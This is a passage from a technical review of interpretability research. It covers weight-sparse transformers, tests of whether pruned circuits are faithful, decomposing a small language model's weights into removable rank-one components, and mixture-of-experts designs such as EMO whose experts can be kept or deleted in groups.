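They think models of this kind will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both problems remain, so weight-sparse training is not yet a practical way to build a large model with removable parts.

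### Bridges to dense models

Since most useful models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate between the two models' residual streams before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's values into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

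Training rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models, and also tests runs that switch from one model to the other. For example, the dense model may run its first two layers, then an encoder converts the residual stream and the sparse model finishes the computation, which should give the same prediction as the dense model alone. Other runs start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Training uses only runs that switch once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

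The researchers could then change one channel in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one. Let $a_t$ be the channel's activation at token $t$, and $a'_t$ its activation on a prompt with the other answer. If $r$ is the direction into which the decoder translates this channel, and $\alpha$ is a chosen strength between 0 and 1, they added

$$\Delta h_t = \alpha\,(a'_t - a_t)\,r$$

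to the dense model's stream. In a string that opened with a double quote, changing the channel for the quote type made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close it with a single quote. A second test changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

These two examples show that the dense model's stream contains directions that influence the right answers. They don't identify the weights that compute the quote type, so an engineer can use a bridge to steer a function but not to extract or remove it.

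Yan and colleagues give an existing model a sparser structure directly, by approximating each weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that contain mostly zeros. The numbers that pass from $A$ to $B$ act as new units, each connected to few inputs and few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, then trained the nonzero values further. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained to be sparse from the start, which had about as many nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million training tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the sparse-trained model used 2.9 billion. Circuits in the converted model also passed the necessity test on the two tasks where those in the sparse-trained model failed.

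In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) leave the weights dense but reduce how many earlier tokens each token attends to. They add an on/off gate to every link between two tokens and train the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss near the original. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the resulting models needed up to 100 times fewer connections between heads and MLP blocks. But this training changes the model, so a small circuit found afterwards may not have existed in the original.

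### Tests of what pruning finds

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main OpenAI experiments with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. One model was dense, and the other three had one nonzero weight in every 64, 200 and 500, respectively. The first task was to continue prompts like "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". The second was a simpler version of name completion, with prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and the answer "him". The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

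The sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but four tests suggested that they didn't show how the full models worked.

In the first, a nonsense task, the circuit had to follow the same kind of prompt with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Training never taught the full model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. It is somewhat reassuring that this circuit was larger than the one for the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes, but 30 is still a small number for an untaught behaviour.

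The nonsense task relied on a distinction the model already made between male and female names, but pruning created the link from gender to the two arbitrary words. The problem is more severe for masks on random weights, where the search constructs a classifier from noise. The original model may likewise use some of an extracted circuit's parts without combining them in the same way.

The second test compared attention patterns. In the full model, the head used in one pronoun circuit attended mainly to the name. Pruning had removed all the query and key nodes, so the head in the circuit attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. The circuit therefore left out the step that the full model uses to find the name.

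Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and full models. One node in a punctuation circuit separated questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Another node, in a circuit for the second pronoun task, carried the gender of the first name to the last token, but in the full model its activation there didn't depend on the first name. Labelling these nodes from the pruned model would therefore misdescribe what they do in the full model.

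The last test used inputs slightly different from those used for pruning. In all the pruning examples for the second pronoun task, the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore get the right answer either by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. On prompts like "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

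The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the right rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the wrong rule even though they had passed the same sufficiency test.

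Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably remove this error, but it wouldn't help with differences that nobody thought to test. Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT subnetworks showed a similar spread on trick sentences.

### How layer normalisation makes a weak circuit look strong

Layer normalisation may explain part of this. It divides the residual stream by its size, which also accounts for some self-repair. Pruning removes most of what the network adds to the stream, so the stream shrinks and the division amplifies whatever is left.

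Let $x$ be the stream after the last layer, $s(x)$ its divisor, and $u$ the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The margin between their logits is

$$\frac{u \cdot x}{s(x)}.$$

Suppose $u \cdot x$ is 20 and the divisor is 10 in the full model, so the margin is 2. If there are only two possible answers, the right one has a probability of 88%. A circuit that keeps only a tenth of the useful signal has $u \cdot x = 2$, but if its divisor falls to 1, its margin is also 2 and the circuit looks sufficient. With the original divisor, its margin would be 0.2 and the probability of the right answer would be 55%.

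Drori prevented this by saving the full model's divisors and using them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On same-gender prompts, they did better in the model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so this difference could be due to luck in the tuning. Either way, reusing the full model's divisors wasn't enough to make the circuits faithful.

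The OpenAI pruning method allows a similar correction to the final logits. After choosing the nodes, Gao and colleagues fit a multiplier and an offset to the circuit's logits because the pruned models are often poorly calibrated. A multiplier of 10 would also increase a logit margin from 0.2 to 2. They say it is unclear whether this fitting step is justified in general.

### A flawed search or a flawed model

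Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. A model could have clean, separate mechanisms even if the search for small circuits picks the wrong nodes. Judging a method only by circuit size and task performance rewards searches that exploit such shortcuts.

Drori's choices may have made the problem worse. Drori used zero ablation for the rest of the project because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The circuits also left out most of the 20 nodes that did the most damage when ablated individually. Many of the missing nodes were active on almost everything and had no obvious meaning. They may only keep the residual stream in its usual range,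 in which case their absence doesn't prove that a circuit has the wrong mechanism.

The criticism applies more to some of the OpenAI circuits than to others. The string and bracket circuits held up under mean ablation and further tests on single nodes, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. The circuits for the other 17 tasks have less support. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. As a partial test, they restricted every node in a circuit to two possible values. This worked for some tasks, but other circuits use the exact strength of a signal, as the bracket circuit does to represent nesting depth.

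Drori suggests first finding a good measure of faithfulness and a pruning method that scores well on it, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One candidate measure involves ablating the most damaging combinations of discarded parts, as researchers already do when they split a model's weights into components.

### Explaining one weight at a time

One can also study sparse models without choosing a task or pruning a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model. The language model then wrote up to 100 small Python functions meant to pick out the same places, for example by checking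 whether the current token is a digit.

To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true. With $L_0$ for the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ for the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ for the loss when the weight acts only where $f$ is true, the recovery is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They also calculated the recovery when the weight acts only where $f$ is false. A good description should have a high recovery when the weight acts only where $f$ is true and a low one when it acts only where $f$ is false. If $L_f$, $L_0$ and $L_\varnothing$ are 2.001, 2.000 and 2.010, the first recovery is 0.9. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the first recovery was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. The function also had to be false at half or more of the positions, so that one that was true almost everywhere couldn't pass.

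The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed when tested on new text. The stricter test used ten separate samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

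The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match either column. The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same text and differ by a factor of about six on the stricter test. This difference supports the idea that sparse training separates functions, and it doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method.

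Still, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Some may have a clear role that these functions can't express because they look only at nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also look back up to eight tokens. Single weights in dense models tend to have very small effects, which are harder to measure. But the sparse models scored higher even among weights with effects of similar size, so this doesn't explain the whole difference.

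Examining individual weights can also reveal functions that aren't apparent from a neuron's activity. One neuron in the Python model seems to be a simple digit detector, but some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for single digits and others for numbers with two or three digits. An engineer could in principle remove one of these functions without changing the rest of the neuron.

However, a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also ablated only one weight at a time. If two weights can each compensate for the loss of the other, both could appear unimportant, and deleting both could worsen predictions at places in the text that neither description covers.

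## Splitting a small language model's weights into separable components

Weight-sparse training makes a model easier to divide into parts, but training such a model takes a lot of compute. Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary trained model. It divides the model's weights rather than its neurons and attention heads, which may be the wrong units because one neuron can serve several functions and one function can be spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues, in work led by the interpretability company Goodfire, split each weight matrix into simpler matrices that add up to the original.

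### Cutting a matrix along directions

The simple matrices all have rank one. Such a matrix measures how much of one direction $V$ its input contains and writes that amount along another direction $U$, so it turns an input $x$ into $U\,(V\cdot x)$. The full matrix is approximately a sum of these pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Here is a small matrix split into two pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

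Suppose this matrix receives only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). It turns the first into (4, 4), all of which comes from the first piece, because the second piece computes 1 − 1 = 0. It turns the second input into (2, −2), all of which comes from the second piece. An engineer can therefore delete either piece without changing the output for the input that the other handles. If each row of the matrix feeds one neuron, deleting the first neuron instead leaves outputs of (0, 4) and (0, −2), which damages both functions.

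The same matrix splits into rank-one pieces in infinitely many other ways. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the useful split would be into its two columns. The right pieces depend on the inputs the model receives, so the method has to learn them from text. It may also use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, since a matrix that works on features in superposition may take part in more computations than it has dimensions.

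### Four requirements and five loss terms

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It has four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Every subset that includes the necessary pieces gives nearly the same output as the full model.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A second neural network estimates which pieces are necessary. It reads the original model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training repeats these steps:

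1. Run the original model on some text and compute the importances.
2. Multiply each piece by a mask value $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ is any number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model with these scaled pieces and measure the KL divergence from its original output.
4. Adjust the pieces and the importance network to reduce this divergence and several penalties.

A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. If $g = 0.4$ and $r = 0.5$, the strength is 0.7. A remainder, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, is added to the pieces so that the total equals $W$ exactly. The remainder always has importance 0, so the output should not depend on it.

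The full loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{worst}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{random}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_3 L_{\Delta}.$$

The first term is the divergence when a search picks the most damaging values of $r$, and the second is the divergence when the values are random. The last term is the average of the remainder's squared entries.

The importance term sums $g^p$ over all pieces and averages the sum over tokens. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, a piece with an importance of 0.5 still adds 0.76 to the sum. Halving a piece's importance therefore cuts its penalty by only about a quarter, which favours importances of exactly zero.

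The frequency term addresses a fault that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in some decompositions, where a piece could serve two unrelated computations, one when its input pointed along $V$ and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a piece in two wouldn't reduce the importance term, because one of the new pieces would still be necessary each time. Splitting does reduce the frequency term, which penalizes each piece in proportion to $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is its total importance. This expression is about 55 for a piece that is necessary at 14 tokens, but totals 42 for two pieces that are each necessary at 7.

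The method had two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original, only a few of which are necessary on any input. In its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component had as many parameters as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged this method impractical because it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Their replacement used rank-one pieces, a trained importance network and random partial ablations, and they tested it mainly on toy models. The 2026 version added the search for damaging combinations and the frequency penalty, and was the first to decompose a whole language model.

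### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can miss two pieces that cancel each other, like parts A and B in the numerical example near the beginning. The mask here can also remove one and keep the other, which changes the output, so training has to mark at least one of them as important.

The joint test also permits decompositions that don't reflect how the model works. For example, a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text when all the other pieces are off. This lookup table would pass perfectly, but it fails when the test allows the other pieces to be partly on, because they interfere with the piece meant to produce the output.

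The stricter requirement would also help with extraction. When Mondorf and colleagues joined two circuits, the union often lost an ability that one of them had. Under this requirement, if one set of pieces is enough for one text and another set for a second, their union should work on both, because it contains the pieces each text needs and the extra ones should make no difference.

Random ablations are a poor test of this requirement. Suppose 100 unimportant pieces each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random strengths, these effects nearly cancel, usually leaving a total within a few tenths of zero. But keeping only the upward half changes the logit by 5. In a decomposition trained without the adversarial search, Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations that made the predictions worse than random ones.

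The same example shows why an unrestricted search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms always add a little noise, and a search could find settings that exploit this noise on any single text. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the search use the same settings for many texts. The noise differs between texts, so settings that do harm on most of them point to a systematic fault. How robust a decomposition needs to be is unresolved, but Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it should at least withstand the ablations someone will realistically want to perform.

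### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The decomposed model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of text. The 24 decomposed matrices contain about 28 million of these parameters. The decomposition had 9,972 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary per token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces without the remainder. The last column gives the point in training when the original model reached the same loss.

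| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model still works when only about 2% of the pieces are kept at each token, but it predicts no better than the original did 12% of the way through training. Small improvements take a lot of compute late in training, so this measure makes a small drop in performance look large.

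The decomposition withstands a short search for damaging combinations but not a long one. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability could not reach a divergence above 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces do far more damage than replacing the model with uniform guessing. An engineer is unlikely to delete such a combination by accident, but the existence of these combinations means the third requirement doesn't hold in full.

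### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is to replace parts of the model with something easier to interpret. A transcoder is a wide substitute for an MLP block, trained to give the same output with only a few of its units active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder can also write directly to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once and compared how much the loss increased under each method. With the usual training for each method, their components raised the loss less than both kinds of transcoder for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts.

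But the pieces had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained only to match each block's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the pieces no longer had a clear lead. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces.

These transcoders worked well only on the type of input they were trained on. Some were trained on the original model's values, and others on values that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When the researchers tested the first kind on inputs with errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. For the pieces, the increase in loss was nearly the same with either type of input. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing each block.

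Transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones when given more units. A transcoder eight times larger used many more units, but varying the number of available weight components by a factor of eight kept the number of active ones between 6,500 and 7,000.

For extraction and excision, the more important difference is that a transcoder is a separate network, so deleting one of its units doesn't determine which weights to change in the original, whereas any selection of the weight components adds up to weights that the original architecture can run.

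### Functions spread over several heads

The pieces can also cross the boundaries between attention heads. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the current token, which supplies the query, and $x'$ the stream at an earlier token, which supplies the key. Splitting the query and key matrices turns the attention score for that pair of tokens into a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot x)\; s_{cc'}\; (V_{c'}\cdot x').$$

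Here $c$ is a query piece, $c'$ is a key piece, and $s_{cc'}$ measures how well their write directions match. This match depends on the head and the distance between the two tokens. Each pair therefore makes its own contribution in every head, which researchers can examine or remove separately.

In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both necessary at more than 96% of tokens, make several heads attend to the previous token. One of these heads gives that token about 60% of its attention, and most researchers would label it a previous-token head, even though it shares the mechanism with other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it. Ablating other query pieces had hardly any effect.

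The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, over shorter distances in some heads and longer ones in others. Another combination detects phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in one head and partly in a second. Deleting the supposed previous-token head would therefore leave some of the previous-token function in other heads and remove part of the boundary function.

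Deleting the shared query piece would have the same problem, because both functions use it. The evidence about punctuation is also weaker, since it comes from the weights and from attention patterns on selected prompts rather than from a separate ablation.

### Pruning for a pronoun and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues next looked for the components behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the components fixed and learned new importances that preserved only this prediction, once with ablations chosen to do damage and once with an ordinary mask that scaled each component by its importance.

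| | Ordinary mask | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the mask applied | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability under adversarial ablation | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. Four carry to the next token the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. They also work on "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, partly because the mask has removed pieces that support other words. Restoring some of those pieces can make the prediction collapse. The circuits that Drori pruned from weight-sparse models also performed well without working as the full models did.

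Six pieces were also enough to predict "his" after "The prince lost". When the researchers ran those six on the princess prompt, the model still predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns are its default.

The second task was to close an angle bracket after two variables separated by a comma. The ordinary mask kept 14 pieces and adversarial pruning kept 158. A further test shows that an ordinary mask can mislead. Removing the second layer's attention output at the last token from the full model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece circuit left the probability near 1 under the ordinary mask but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, close to the full model's result.

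The six pieces of the smaller circuit give the right pronoun on this prompt if all the others are removed. They may fail if the extracted model keeps other pieces for other tasks, and they don't identify what an engineer would have to delete to remove the ability. The larger circuits are also incomplete, as the drop from 0.586 to 0.443 shows. Each was fitted to a single prompt, although 95 of the 150 pieces in the princess circuit also appeared in the corresponding circuit for the prince.

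### Rewriting one piece by hand

If a piece has a known role, one should be able to change it without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They edited one of them so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", as a surprised face. The edit left the read direction $V$ alone and replaced the write direction:

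$$U \;\rightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|},$$

where $u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this piece has a negative reading on emoticons, so the two signs cancel.

The edit made "o" much more likely but had some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters (small additions to the same weight matrix) to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit within 20 tokens of an emoticon but larger ones elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit in both places.

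Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that the edit needed no training, although the decomposition it relies on took 400,000 training steps. The researchers say they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. The edit shows that at least one piece has a role specific enough to change predictably, but a function spread over 150 pieces would be much harder to rewrite.

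### Scale, cost and the removal of whole abilities

The largest model decomposed in this work is tiny by current standards, and the computation required may rise steeply with model size. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 52 billion for training the model. Multiplying weights by tokens gives a rough estimate that the importance network alone took twice as much computation as the original training. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks and possibly more steps of adversarial search.

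It is also unclear whether the pieces are the model's real mechanisms. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for whole pieces, where 1 means identical. These values are well above those for untrained pieces (0.13, 0.13 and 0.01) but far below 1. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, much as name completion in GPT-2 small has many sufficient circuits.

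The requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights also limits what they can separate. For example, with the five features arranged around a circle in two dimensions, one piece per feature can reproduce a matrix that passes every input on unchanged only if each piece has a strength of 0.4. Each feature's own piece then supplies 40% of its signal and the other four supply the rest, so no feature has a piece that works alone. The sensible description is a single two-dimensional mechanism that serves all five features, and removing it would affect them all.

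A small number of necessary pieces also doesn't guarantee a small extracted model. The 205 pieces change from token to token, and a model for a whole task would need every piece that is necessary for any token in the task's texts. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't measure how many that is. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns holds 589,824 numbers, while each piece takes 1,536, so storing the pieces separately saves space only if fewer than 384 remain.

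The main experiments test excision only on single predictions. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped components that tend to be important together. Selected groups largely restored bracket and pronoun predictions, but removing them disrupted predictions on unrelated text more than removing groups formed by rival methods did.

A later, informal experiment on the same model came closer to removing a whole ability. It trained only one number, the strength of a component that seemed specific to German. German predictions fell to the level of guessing, with little damage to English, French or Spanish. Italian predictions also suffered, and a closer look showed that the component responded to Italian too. The best setting made the strength negative, so the component actively worsened German predictions. This suppresses the ability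 without deleting it, since changing the number back would restore it.

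## Mixture-of-experts models whose experts can be used in groups

Bushnaq and colleagues had to work out where to divide a model's weights, but many of the largest language models already consist of blocks that run separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer typically has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. For each token, a small network called the router picks a few experts to run. Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at token $t$ and $r(x_t)$ the router's scores, one per expert. Then

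$$p_t = \text{softmax}(r(x_t)), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i\in K_t} p_{t,i}\,E_i(x_t) + \sum_j E_j^{(s)}(x_t).$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $K_t$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. The second sum covers the shared experts, which some models run on every token.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about three billion of its 35 billion weights on any token but has to keep all of them available. Someone who only wants help with coding might hope to keep the coding experts and delete the rest. Deleting an expert only requires removing its matrices and its row in the router. The remaining matrices stay whole, so the smaller model runs on ordinary hardware, unlike a model left with scattered weights.

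Unlike ordinary ablation, deleting an expert makes the router choose another in its place. Suppose a token's two active experts are A and B, with router probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and C comes next with 0.1. Many models rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to 1, which gives A a weight of 0.625 and B a weight of 0.375. If B is deleted, C runs instead with a weight of about 0.17, and A's weight rises to about 0.83. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of substitution as the main source of error when experts are deleted.

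### Experts for prepositions

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model as a baseline for their own design, with 14 billion weights, 128 experts per layer and eight active experts per token. They tested it on school and university subjects, keeping only the experts most relevant to each subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept 25% of the experts, and by about 15 when they kept 12.5%. The full model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point loss leaves accuracy only slightly above chance.

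To find out what the experts were doing, researchers grouped tokens that the router treated similarly. The groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. *EMO* (2026), Ai2's announcement of the model it released, gives the example of a health article whose largest group is possessives and definite articles, a group it shares with texts on every other subject. If different experts handle different types of word, any ordinary paragraph needs most of the experts.

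The usual training method contributes to this. To stop the router from sending everything to a few experts, it adds a load-balancing loss,

$$L_{\text{LB}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of routed experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With one active expert per token, the loss is 1 if the experts share the tokens equally and $n$ if one expert receives them all. *ModuleFormer* (2023) points out that this forces the model to use every expert, which makes it more costly to remove any of them.

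Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal states, which needn't match human categories unless training includes an objective to make it do so. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes, by analogy with superposition, that each expert handles a scattered collection of very narrow topics.

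Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. For each domain, such as mathematics or medicine, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Of the neurons selected for only one domain, 66 to 83% were in 13 to 23% of the experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains. This would explain why some researchers find that routing varies by subject while others find no clear boundaries. Deleting whole experts is therefore an imprecise way to remove a subject, because it also removes neurons used for other subjects.

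How heavily an expert is used is also a poor guide to its importance. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) grouped the experts of a 128-expert model by their routing and recorded each group's supposed role before ablating anything. It counted only effects larger than those of ablating the same number of random experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test, and one group of heavily used experts was redundant.

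### One pool of experts per document

One way to get separable experts is to decide in advance what each will learn. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), data owners train experts on their own closed datasets and combine them later without joint training. A user can then include or exclude an expert, along with the influence of its data, whenever the model runs. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by a relative 41% on average. But someone has to define the domains beforehand, and a new use may not match any of them.

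ModuleFormer lets training determine how the experts divide the work. One loss encourages a strong statistical link between tokens and experts, and another concentrates the work in fewer experts during fine-tuning. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and got considerably worse when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts.

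Their own design, EMO, relies on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. During training, all tokens in a document must choose their experts from a shared pool. The router selects this pool by averaging its probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens and taking the $d$ highest:

$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right), \qquad \hat{p}_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}}{\sum_{j\in D}p_{t,j}} \ \text{ for } i \in D.$$

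Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero. Each token then uses its top $k$ experts under $\hat{p}_t$, plus the shared expert.

Here is an example with three tokens from a medical text, four experts, one active expert per token and a pool of two.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Ordinary choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | D | A |
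| patient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | A | A |
| coughed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | B | B |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | | |

A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would send "The" to D, which may specialise in articles. EMO sends it to A, whose probability becomes 0.25/0.35 = 0.71. This document therefore trains A to handle "The" in medical text and leaves D unchanged. Over many documents, each group of experts should learn the common words used in its subjects, with some duplication between groups.

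The pools conflict with load balancing if the load-balancing loss is calculated for each document separately. Suppose one document uses only experts A and B, in equal shares, and another uses only C and D. Each document then has a loss of 4(½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2, and training pushes both to spread over all four experts. If the loss is calculated over the two documents together, it is 1, its minimum, because each expert has a quarter of the tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore measured expert usage over many documents at once. Training was unstable when they balanced the load over only a few.

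The size of the pool used in training also matters. An early version trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128, so it had adapted to one size. The researchers then drew the pool size $d$ at random for each document, from the number of active experts to the number of routed experts. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128, and it improved results at every other size they tried.

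### Keeping a quarter or an eighth of EMO

The final model has the same architecture as the baseline, and both were trained on one trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the full EMO model matches the baseline, but it is slightly worse on four of the five sets of tests.

| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five text-generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
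| Ordinary | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

Shorter training runs on 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four benchmarks, so the pools probably do cause the losses. The losses are small, although EMO solves about one-seventh fewer of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K (12.0 against 13.9).

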